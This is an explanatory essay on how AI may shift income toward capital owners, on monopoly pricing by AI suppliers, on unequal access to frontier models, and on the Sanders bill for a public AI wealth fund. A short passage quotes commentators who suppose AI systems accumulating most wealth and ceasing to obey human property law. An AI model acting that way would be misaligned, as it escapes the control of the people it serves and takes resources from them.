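Small investors might miss the best returns even if they saved hard. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, so the profits from that growth go to founders, early employees and large private investors. Privately held companies owned 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and own 19% now. Trammell and Patel connect the rise to secret technology. When most of a company's value lies in methods it cannot reveal, investors need experts to assess it, and small savers can't afford them. Trammell and Patel expect the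 trend to continue but allow that AI might make such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

A lower return leaves an investor with much less over a lifetime. An investment of $10,000 grows to about $469,000 in fifty years at 8% a year, and to about $1.17 million at 10%.

At present, new entrepreneurs regularly overtake old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once AI does the entrepreneur's work, because the entrepreneurs would then be AI systems, which are capital that somebody already owns. Wages also let people with no inheritance save and retire with some wealth. If labour lost its value, children would have to live on what their parents gave them. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to put more of their money into trusts that stop heirs from spending it.

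The gains would also be divided unequally between countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources.

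### When a falling share also means falling wages

The wage more than doubles in every row of the table above, including the one where labour's share drops to 41%. If σ is 1.5 and capital per worker grows a thousandfold, labour's share falls to 13%, but the wage still rises to 21 times its starting level. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that wages might even be very high under full automation. Their argument is about the gap between owners and everyone else, not about whether workers get poorer.

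But the table changes only the amount of capital. Automation also takes tasks away from people, which is like raising α, and then wages can fall. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, show when this happens, using a rule that holds in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale:

productivity gain = (labour share × % change in average wage) + (capital share × % change in the cost of renting capital)

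Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5% and capital's share of income is 34.5%. If the cost of renting capital stays the same, workers get the whole gain and the average wage rises by 3.8%. If that cost rises by 10%, owners take 3.45%, which is more than the entire 2.5% gain, so the average wage has to fall by about 1.5%.

So wages fall if automation saves little money and also makes capital dearer. Textbook models rule out the second of these in the long run. They assume that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, so a rise in demand brings forth more machines until the return is back where it started. Moll and colleagues assume instead that fortunes do not last. People die without leaving much to their children, or spend everything, or lose it in a failed business. Other families must keep building new fortunes to replace the ones that vanish, and they do so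 only if the return is high enough:

return on wealth = ρ + p × θ × (capital's share of income after depreciation)

Here ρ is the return that makes people willing to wait for their money, p is how often fortunes vanish, and θ is how reluctant people are to cut spending now to spend more later. When automation raises capital's share, the economy needs more wealth relative to wages, and people will build that wealth only if the return rises permanently.

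Moll and colleagues worked through an example in which automation raises capital's share of income as much as it rose in the US between 1980 and 2014. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and the average wage is 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run than it would have been otherwise. In a fuller version with risky investments, a measure of income inequality among the very rich rises from 0.54 to 0.65. This means the income needed to be in the top 0.1% rises from about 3.5 times to about 4.5 times the income needed to be in the top 1%. The increase in the measure is about three-quarters of what Piketty and two colleagues estimated for the US.

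Investors' actual returns fit this account reasonably well. Interest on safe government debt has fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Other factors, such as firms' growing power to set prices, could also have raised it.

Workers could fare even worse, without capital becoming more expensive, if machines could do everything people can do. No employer would then pay a person more than the machine costs. For example, AI might do a clerk's whole job for $5,000 a year, and every other job the clerk could move to for about as little. Wages would then fall along with the price of the machines.

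### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

Earlier automation mostly took routine work from people with low or middling pay. AI can do a lot of what well-paid people do, so it might make wages more equal and wealth less equal. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, tested this idea using survey data on British households and the model by Moll and colleagues.

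They found that about 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) have jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% near the bottom (the 10th). The well-paid workers also have the most wealth and keep more of it in shares and other risky investments that could gain from AI. In the model, they lose pay as machines take over their tasks, but the highest earners among them gain more from higher investment returns than they lose in pay.

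| Scenario | Gini for wages | Gini for wealth | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +0.2% |
| AI replaces labour in exposed jobs | −1.73 | +7.18 | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | −0.5% |

*Changes in the Gini coefficients are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI scenarios run from 2014 to 2048.*

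In the last scenario, firms adopt much more AI because replacing expensive workers saves more money. Output rises by 20.7%, yet the average wage falls slightly, so almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. The fall in wage inequality is less certain than the rise in wealth inequality, because it nearly disappears when Rockall and colleagues allow for AI making well-paid workers more productive at the tasks they keep.

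These figures depend on large assumptions. In the first two AI scenarios, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise capital's share as much as earlier automation did. Workers in the model lose tasks but never their jobs, and they cannot change occupation. The model therefore leaves out workers who are dismissed, like the four clerks at the claims office, and people who are never hired.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a working paper in 2026 with a more extreme scenario. The model, by Korinek and several co-authors, lets users enter their own guesses about how many tasks AI can do, how many firms use it and how often it replaces people. According to The State of AI, under one setting capital income is 81.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, and nearly all of the gain goes to owners. The model calculates what the guesses imply but provides no evidence for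 them.

### Would capital's share ever reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but he objects to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. Capital's share could level off at 60%, 70% or 80%.

The share can keep rising towards 100% only if investors want to keep adding capital forever. They will buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware loses value fast because newer chips are better. Albrecht puts the loss at about 30% a year and the reward for waiting at 3%, so each new machine has to earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines there already are.

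A σ above 1 is not enough for Trammell and Patel's conclusion, which also requires technology to keep making capital more productive. With σ above 1, the return on capital never falls to zero, but it does fall towards a fraction α^(1/(σ − 1)) of its starting value. In the example above, with α = 0.4 and σ = 1.5, that fraction is 0.4², or 16%. A machine that earned 40% of its price each year at the start would end up earning 6.4%, and investors would have stopped buying long before then. If σ were 3, the return would level off at 25%, which is still too low to keep them buying.

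They do expect that, and it weakens Albrecht's figure of 33%. A chip that has lost value only because a better one exists can still do as much computing as before, and its owner can replace it with a better one for the same money. If $1,000 buys more computing every year, the income from a newly invested $1,000 can rise while the hurdle stays the same, provided people keep finding uses for the extra computing. Albrecht accepts that progress has opposing effects and does not claim to know which is stronger. AI chips also don't always lose value quickly. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made computing more valuable.

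Albrecht is probably right that a capital share of exactly 100% is an extreme case, but that may be little comfort to someone who lives on wages. If 70% of income went to capital, labour's share would be half what it is today, and whether wages fell would depend on how much output had grown.

### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 4% a year after tax, a 20% tax on the return means an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 5%, so workers have less capital to work with and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. Albrecht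 adds that the easier it is to replace labour with capital, the more a tax on capital reduces the amount of it.

When Rockall and colleagues add a 15% tax on capital to the IMF model, the Gini coefficient for wealth falls by 3.7 points, but output falls by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht has missed the point. Trammell and Patel want to reduce inequality, and a government can do that by handing out the money it raises, even if wages fall. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would let everyone live extremely well in a world rich enough to have automated everything.

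Albrecht's argument also assumes that savers will not accept less than a fixed return. In Moll and colleagues' model, some savers keep saving even at a lower return, so owners would bear part of the tax. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does now, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. The dispute is partly about how savers behave, which economists can measure, and partly about how much growth is worth giving up for equality.

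### Would today's owners keep what they own?

Zvi agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. "This is basic math." But several of those premises go unstated:

- Humans survive and do well in a world full of machines that are more capable than they are.
- Humans, and not AI systems, go on owning most of the capital.
- People can still make sensible decisions about their investments.
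- Courts and governments respect private property without limit, even when somebody claims a galaxy.

Zvi doubts all of them. He argues that if the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and would gradually end up with most of the wealth. If it did not, they would find it hard to trade or sign contracts, and an economy that ran on AI would work badly. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so powerful and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025.

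This objection is much stronger for the distant future than for the next ten years, when courts will probably still enforce shareholders' rights. It is also no reason for workers to feel safer, because if today's owners lose their capital to machines or to whoever controls the machines, people who own nothing are unlikely to get it.

Zvi is less troubled than Trammell and Patel by inequality itself, and would be happy with a long life and a thousand times today's wealth even if other people owned galaxies. Zvi worries more that great wealth turns into political power. In the past, rulers and employers needed ordinary people to work and fight, which gave those people some say in how they were governed. Trammell and Patel hope this influence can outlast the need for human labour, since power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, and new technology may spread that ability widely.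 Zvi agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's capacity for useful violence to shrink along with the value of their work. If Kulveit is right, voters who want to tax the owners of the machines would have to do it while governments still need ordinary people.

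## The view that access to the strongest models decides who gains

A person who owns no shares in an AI company can still gain from AI by using it, like the dismissed clerk who rents the office's AI model and handles claims from home. A clerk can handle 1,000 claims a year without AI and about 1,667 with it. Competition has pushed the price down to $36 a claim, so if there is enough work, this clerk takes in $60,000, pays the supplier $10,000 and earns $50,000, as much as before. A second dismissed clerk, who works without AI, also has to charge $36 a claim and earns $36,000. To make up the $14,000 difference from dividends, the second clerk would need $280,000 of shares paying 5% a year.

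The first clerk's income also depends on what competitors use. Suppose a developer rents a new model only to large firms, which can then handle a claim for $25, while the price of the clerk's older model drops from $6 a claim to $1. After matching the large firms' price, the clerk keeps $24 a claim, or $40,000 a year. That is a fifth less than before, even though the older model works as well as ever and is cheaper to use.

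People who think access decides who gains accept that cheap AI will spread, but they think the newest models will go to a few, who will use them to outdo everyone else.

### Bargaining with a weaker model

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The researchers ran the same market four times. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

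Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Customers usually leave a supplier whose product serves them badly, but they have no reason to leave if they cannot tell that it does.

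This was a small market among colleagues, and the comparison was between a company's best model and its smallest. Haggling is also a contest, and a better model may be worth much less in other work.

### Why the newest models may stay scarce

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in his May 2026 essay *Cut Off* that soon only some customers will be able to get frontier models. He is answering people who expect AI to become so abundant that success will depend only on using it well, and he gives three reasons to doubt their view.

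The first is security. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so its developer may give it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April. Vetted customers come next, and the general public may have to wait until the model is no longer the best. Developers also want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. If rivals can do this within six months, the developer has only six months to earn back its research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and narrower access.

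Computing power is also scarce. Selling one more copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could be serving somebody else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Leicht expects that if this continues, tokens will go to the buyers who can pay the most or earn the most from them. The US government might also give American firms priority.

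Leicht's third reason is that once US officials have a formal say over who gets a model, they can use that power for purposes other than security. He points out that the Trump administration has already threatened to withhold intelligence from allies during trade talks.

Leicht thinks falling prices do not solve the problem because they apply to old capabilities. Doing what Mythos does today may cost very little next year, but that does not make Mythos's successor cheap, and the best models have been getting more expensive for years. The clerk with the $1 model was in this position.

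He predicts that US security agencies will get each new model first, followed by selected American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else will use it through chatbots and other products that limit what they can do with it. By the time anyone can use the model freely, its successor will be going through the same stages.

Leicht wants governments to prevent this by making the world harder to attack and building many more data centres, some of which US allies would host in return for guaranteed access.

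Leicht is mainly concerned with countries, and his argument is weaker for workers within the United States. In his later essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he says Americans are relatively well protected because they can vote to tax or regulate the AI companies. A clerk in Portugal can't do that, but may still lose work to a firm in Ohio with a better model. Even in Ohio, though, a clerk working alone would be near the back of the queue for access that Leicht describes.

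### Does a delay of a few months matter?

The obvious objection is that the second-best models are only months behind, and anyone can have them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download and run without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. Some measures show a longer delay:

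- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.
- *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

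Leicht doubts that followers will stay this close to the best models. He told 80,000 Hours that some keep up by watching those models and copying from them, so restricting access would slow them down. He thinks a lead of twelve months may be more realistic than four. Followers also have less money for chips, and Chinese developers seem to be giving up on open releases.

If he is right, the gap should grow as developers tighten access. Epoch found that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but most of that period came before the restrictions on Mythos, so the finding is weak evidence about their effect.

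Leicht's other reply is that even a small lead can decide contests such as hacking and financial trading. A country might also use a lead of a few months to speed up its research and so extend the lead.

Most claims handling is not a contest of this kind. The newest model would hurt the clerk at home only if it made the work much cheaper or took over tasks that older models could not do.

### Availability, quality and quantity

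Two people may both have access to AI and still be very unequal. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways access to agents can differ. The dispute between an insurer and a family with a burst pipe shows how each could matter.

An agent is **available** to a family only if it is offered where they live and the law and local infrastructure allow its use. The family must also be able to afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. Even if they can download a model, somebody has to supply computers to run it and software that lets it act.

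An agent's **quality** covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament, and ability to use other systems. A pushy agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues think intelligence and the ability to use other systems matter most. If the insurer's agent can look up repair costs in a private database and the family's cannot, the family may lose the argument even if both agents run on the same model.

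**Quantity** is the number of agents a person can run. An insurer might set fifty agents to look for reasons to refuse a claim, while the family making it can pay for only one. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one, especially if they have different tools or roles, but fifty identical agents mostly repeat one another's work.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. Using many of them is more like directing a staff than owning a better tool. Agents also deal directly with other agents, so the better one can win a negotiation without either owner taking part. They doubt that we can learn much about agents from the early experiments, in which AI helped weaker workers most, because people in those experiments did the work with AI's help, whereas an agent may run the whole process.

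Agents could also make people more equal. A small firm might use them for work that used to take a large staff, and a family might use one to compare insurers or claim benefits it did not know about. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the early evidence that people with weaker agents get worse deals, but argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. The clerk at home, for example, could send an agent to find insurers directly instead of paying a marketplace for introductions.

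Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Sharp and colleagues offer a way to classify the differences and say researchers still need to measure how agents affect people with different incomes.

### What a sole supplier can charge

People who can rent the best model may still gain little from it if only one company sells it. The claims office saved $200,000 in wages and paid its AI supplier $60,000. If no other system could do the work, the supplier could charge $199,000, and the office would still save $1,000 by replacing the four clerks. That would leave almost nothing for the insurers, the remaining clerks or the office's owners.

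*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines how much power such a supplier has. In its main model, a small country imports AI from a single foreign company. Firms in one industry either adopt the AI fully or do without it. Those that adopt it no longer need unskilled workers, who move to another industry and push down pay there.

The supplier can charge in two ways. A usage fee rises with the amount of work the AI does, and an access fee is a fixed sum that a firm pays to use the AI at all. A firm will accept any combination that leaves it no worse off than hiring people. The highest usage fee is:

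c × (F ÷ (F + A))^(1/(e − 1)) − w

Here c is the cost per claim without AI, and w is the wages the office still pays per claim with AI. A is the access fee, F is the firm's other fixed costs, and e measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper firm.

If there is no access fee, the middle part equals 1. The six remaining clerks cost $30 a claim with or without AI, so the highest usage fee is what it would cost to hire the other four back. That cost depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Once other offices have also dismissed clerks, many people are looking for work and will accept lower pay.

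| Pay a displaced clerk would accept | Cost of hiring four | Highest usage fee |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $20 a claim |
| $40,000 | $160,000 | $16 a claim |
| $30,000 | $120,000 | $12 a claim |

*The six remaining clerks earn $50,000 in every row.*

When displaced clerks are willing to work for $40,000, competition between offices lowers the price of handling a claim from $50 to $46. The insurers save $40,000 a year, which is what the four clerks together lose if they find other jobs at $40,000. The supplier's $160,000 equals the value of everything the four now produce in those jobs, so the supplier gets the whole productivity gain. If the clerks found better jobs, they would lose less, but the supplier could also charge more.

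A regulator might respond by capping the usage fee at $6. But the office would still pay up to $160,000 to avoid hiring four people, so the supplier could collect the other $100,000 as an annual access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees.

Moving the money into an access fee can also shut out small firms. A fee of $100,000 adds $5 to the cost of each claim at an office that handles 20,000 a year, and about $60 for the clerk working alone. The supplier might offer small customers a cheaper licence, but it wouldn't need to if large offices brought in enough money. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, where all firms are alike, a higher access fee leaves fewer firms in business and customers with less choice.

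Athey and Scott Morton also find that displaced workers can suffer a "double harm." They first lose pay when cheap AI arrives. If the supplier then raises its price, firms in this model that have adopted AI keep using it until the fee reaches the limit. Until then, the higher price creates no jobs for displaced workers, but it makes goods more expensive and sends more money abroad.

That result depends on the AI being imported, or on its profits reaching few people at home. It can also fail if the industry that takes in displaced workers cannot easily use them in place of skilled ones, because a higher AI price may then raise their pay.

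Open-weight models limit what the supplier of the strongest model can charge, even if they never catch up with it. If last year's open-weight model can do the four clerks' work for $6 a claim, the newest model's supplier can charge at most $6 plus whatever the improvement is worth to the office. The clerks may still lose their jobs, but insurers will get more of the savings.

### Would displaced workers prefer a monopoly?

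*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, reaches a different conclusion about displaced workers when one company controls AI. In their model, AI does the same work as some people, such as customer-service staff and routine programmers. Others, such as AI engineers, can either build AI or work alongside it in other industries. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, does neither kind of work but gains as the economy grows.

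Under competition, the first group's pay falls with the price of AI. A monopolist keeps the price up by producing less AI, so fewer workers lose their tasks and pay falls more slowly.

The table applies Jackson and Kanik's equations to a simple case in which AI is four times as productive as when firms began to use it.

| Income | Before AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers AI can replace | 50 | 25 | 34.7 |
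| Workers who can build AI | 50 | 100 | 72.1 |
| AI supplier's profit | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 118.6 |

*The two groups of workers are equal in size and equally important in making other goods. Only the second group builds AI, and the example leaves out the third group.*

Without redistribution, replaceable workers do better under the monopoly, with 34.7 instead of 25. This conflicts with the "double harm" because Jackson and Kanik let firms use a little more or less AI as its price changes, while Athey and Scott Morton make the choice all or nothing. Jackson and Kanik's model better fits an office that can use AI for some claims and clerks for others, while Athey and Scott Morton's is closer to one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. Jackson and Kanik's model also keeps the profits within the economy.

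Redistribution reverses the result. A government could bring replaceable workers back up to 50 and leave the AI builders with 75 under competition, but with only 56.8 under the monopoly if it didn't tax the supplier. In a model with a single AI supplier, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) also find that the economy produces most when the supplier charges only what AI costs to make.

So a monopoly protects displaced workers only if nobody compensates them, and then only partly. At first, even taxing away the monopolist's whole profit would not cover their losses. In the example, they have lost 15.3 and the profit is 11.8. Jackson and Kanik find that profit covers the loss only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the workers who gained.

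## The left's case for public ownership of AI companies

A government that wants to share out an AI supplier's profit can tax that profit every year, as in Jackson and Kanik's example, or own part of the supplier. Ownership also gives the government a vote on what the company does. Many on the American left now prefer ownership, and most of their debate is about a bill by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont.

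### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or dividends. This one would hold half of every large AI company in the country.

Each company would pay a one-time tax in stock, issuing new shares to the Treasury at no charge until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep every share they had, but someone who owned 10% of the company before the tax would own 5% after it.

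The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business:

- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations
- running AI data centres
- making chips and other hardware for those data centres, or for training and running models at scale
- researching or making advanced robots

A company that also does other things, as Google does, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the tax would fall only on that part. If a company paid too little, the government's share would go up to 60%. Most companies that moved abroad to escape the tax would still count as American.

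"One-time" is a little misleading. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares. After the fund receives its matching shares, its stake is worth $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. They have given up $5 billion for the company to raise $10 billion, so they would have a strong reason to prefer that it borrow instead.

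A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent labour, and others would need experience in fields such as fund management, AI or privacy. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

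The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on payments to every American and on things like health care, education and housing. It would have to pass a law to release the money.

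The bill has not moved since June, as far as the public record shows. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and in August BillTrack50's page on the bill (2026) listed one sponsor and no later action. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) still described it as a proposal on August 28. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

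### Why take stock?

Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, finds three reasons in Sanders's case for public ownership: AI companies built their models from everyone's work, shares come with votes, and the returns would go to the public.

The bill makes the first of these arguments in strong terms. It calls AI a "public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, and it accuses a few "oligarchs" of essentially stealing them. Bruenig argues more mildly that the companies got a valuable input without paying for it, so part of their profit is a windfall. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, disputes that the use of public data gives the public a claim on the gains, since a novelist learns from other people's books without owing their authors a share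 of the royalties.

Even if the companies owe something, the argument does not justify setting the amount at half. It also fits some companies much better than others. A chip maker has not trained a model on anybody's writing, yet the bill would take half of its AI business too.

The argument about votes is more practical. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders. To pass something, it would need a few private shareholders to agree or not vote. Bruenig thinks this control suits an industry that changes fast and carries serious risks, because an owner can act at once, while a new law or regulation may take years.

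The argument about returns is that if Trammell and Patel are right that income will move from workers to the owners of capital, people who own no capital will need some. This argument does not depend on who wrote the training data. The fund would give every American an equal stake, which would be worth most in the future that workers have most reason to fear. A clerk whose pay collapsed because AI could do all office work would own a small part of the companies that made the AI.

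Existing shareholders would bear the cost. Most of them are well off, but a clerk whose pension fund holds a small stake in an AI supplier would lose half of that stake and get a share of the public stake.

### Guastella, Burgis and full nationalisation

Some of Sanders's supporters want to go further. Dustin Guastella and Ben Burgis both praised his plan in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and called for nationalising AI companies, according to a later essay in the same magazine, *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*.

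*Jacobin*'s *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* also argues that AI companies took humanity's collective work, and adds an argument about risk. Financiers plan to put about $700 billion into AI this year, and AI stocks make up about a third of the stock market. If the technology works as promised, it will put a great many people out of work. If the boom is a bubble, its collapse could bring down the world economy. The government will have to deal with the damage either way, so the essay argues that any bailout should take the form of nationalisation.

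These two dangers call for different timing, though. After a crash, the companies would be cheap and their owners desperate for help, so the government could take them over with little resistance. But if AI succeeds, a government that waited for a crash will have let the gains go to private owners. Sanders's bill addresses this second case. It would take the shares now and forbid using the fund's money to rescue a failing company.

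Several AI executives have predicted that AI will destroy a huge share of existing jobs. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, also in *Jacobin*, argues that if they are right, they can hardly complain that it is unfair for the public to take part of their companies. This is a good answer to those executives, but it is less useful against a shareholder who never made such a prediction, or against someone who thinks the predictions are hype.

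### From $1,000 a year to $150

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. An annual payout of five per cent would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million Americans.

Bruenig's figure for the stake is much lower. He writes that the tax would transfer "over $1 trillion" of stock, which would pay about $150 each. The figure in *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, is in between.

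| Estimate | Companies counted | Public stake | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's office | No list given | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Washington Examiner | Top seven AI companies | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $365 |
| Bruenig | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini business | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $150 |

*Bruenig's figure is "over" $1 trillion, so the last row is a lower bound.*

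The estimates differ mainly because they count different companies. Bruenig counts three model developers. One of them, Anthropic, was recently worth $965 billion according to the Associated Press, so half of it comes to more than $480 billion. A half stake worth $7 trillion implies businesses worth $14 trillion, far more than those three. Neither the press release nor the accompanying bill summary lists the companies, but the bill covers chips, data centres and robots as well as models. The higher estimate therefore probably includes chip makers such as Nvidia and the AI operations of the large cloud companies. Those operations have no share price of their own, so nobody can say exactly what half of them would be worth.

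All three estimates also assume share prices would stay the same. If directors could put other goals ahead of profit, investors would probably pay less for the remaining shares, and the public's half would lose value too. The more the commission used its votes to protect workers at the companies' expense, the less it would have to hand out.

Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, pointed out in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. When asked what would happen if they remained unprofitable, Sanders said, "We will see what happens," and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had been given. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. If the whole $350 billion came from company dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Until they can do that,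 an American who owns $20,000 of AI stock through the fund might receive very little from it.

Sanders usually cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. The state built that fund from oil revenue, and it paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. It has over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, and the state spends part of its earnings on public services. Sanders's fund would have to make the same payment with about a sixth as much money per person.

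The $1,000 would replace 2% of a displaced clerk's old salary. The fund would need to be worth about $68 trillion to pay everyone $10,000 at the same 5% rate. Sanders says its value could grow a lot if the companies do, and if AI stocks rose tenfold, AI might well have replaced a lot of labour. Until then, the payment would be a modest supplement to wages.

Rival proposals would pay Americans much less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should have shares in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman was floating a 5% stake. Under the same payout rule, that would pay each American about $100 a year at Sanders's valuation, or $15 at Bruenig's. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes without specifying their size.

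### What would a bad government do with half the votes?

Dean Baker, an economist on the left, thinks Trump has shown why the federal government should not run businesses. In a passage Bruenig quotes, Baker accuses Trump of using the government to enrich his family and to make private companies suppress criticism, and asks why any progressive would want to give him more power.

Bruenig finds this baffling. Baker's example of suppressed criticism is CBS, a broadcaster in which the government owns no stake. The administration also shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any shares in the company. Trump has done little with the companies the federal government does own. The most important example Bruenig can find from his first term is that he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, from outsourcing some computing jobs. More recently, the administration has acquired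 stakes in 29 companies and has used them mainly to keep a US Steel plant in Illinois open.

Bruenig is right that private ownership does not protect a company from a determined president. But his examples do not rule out that public ownership would add to the danger. A president has much more to gain from influencing what a popular chatbot tells people about an election than from interfering with Amtrak. Bruenig also praises public ownership because it gives the state quicker and finer control than regulation does, but a bad government would have that control too.

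Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raise this worry in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026). They fear that a government with a large stake could restrict the content AI systems produce and obtain users' private data. They cite a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product. That happened without public ownership, so Bruenig could cite it as well.

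A lot would depend on the commission. Its members would have some independence because of limits on removing them, and at least three of the seven would have to come from outside the president's party. But the majority leader and the Speaker would write the lists of candidates. When one party holds the White House and both chambers, as the Republicans do in 2026, its leaders would choose who could fill every seat, including the one for labour.

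### Can the government regulate companies it owns?

A government that owns half of an AI company loses money when a new safety rule lowers the share price. Huddleston and DeHaven expect regulators to hesitate in such cases, and government buyers to favour companies the state partly owns. Even a small stake could give the government a reason to help a company grow. Axios (2026) calculates in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

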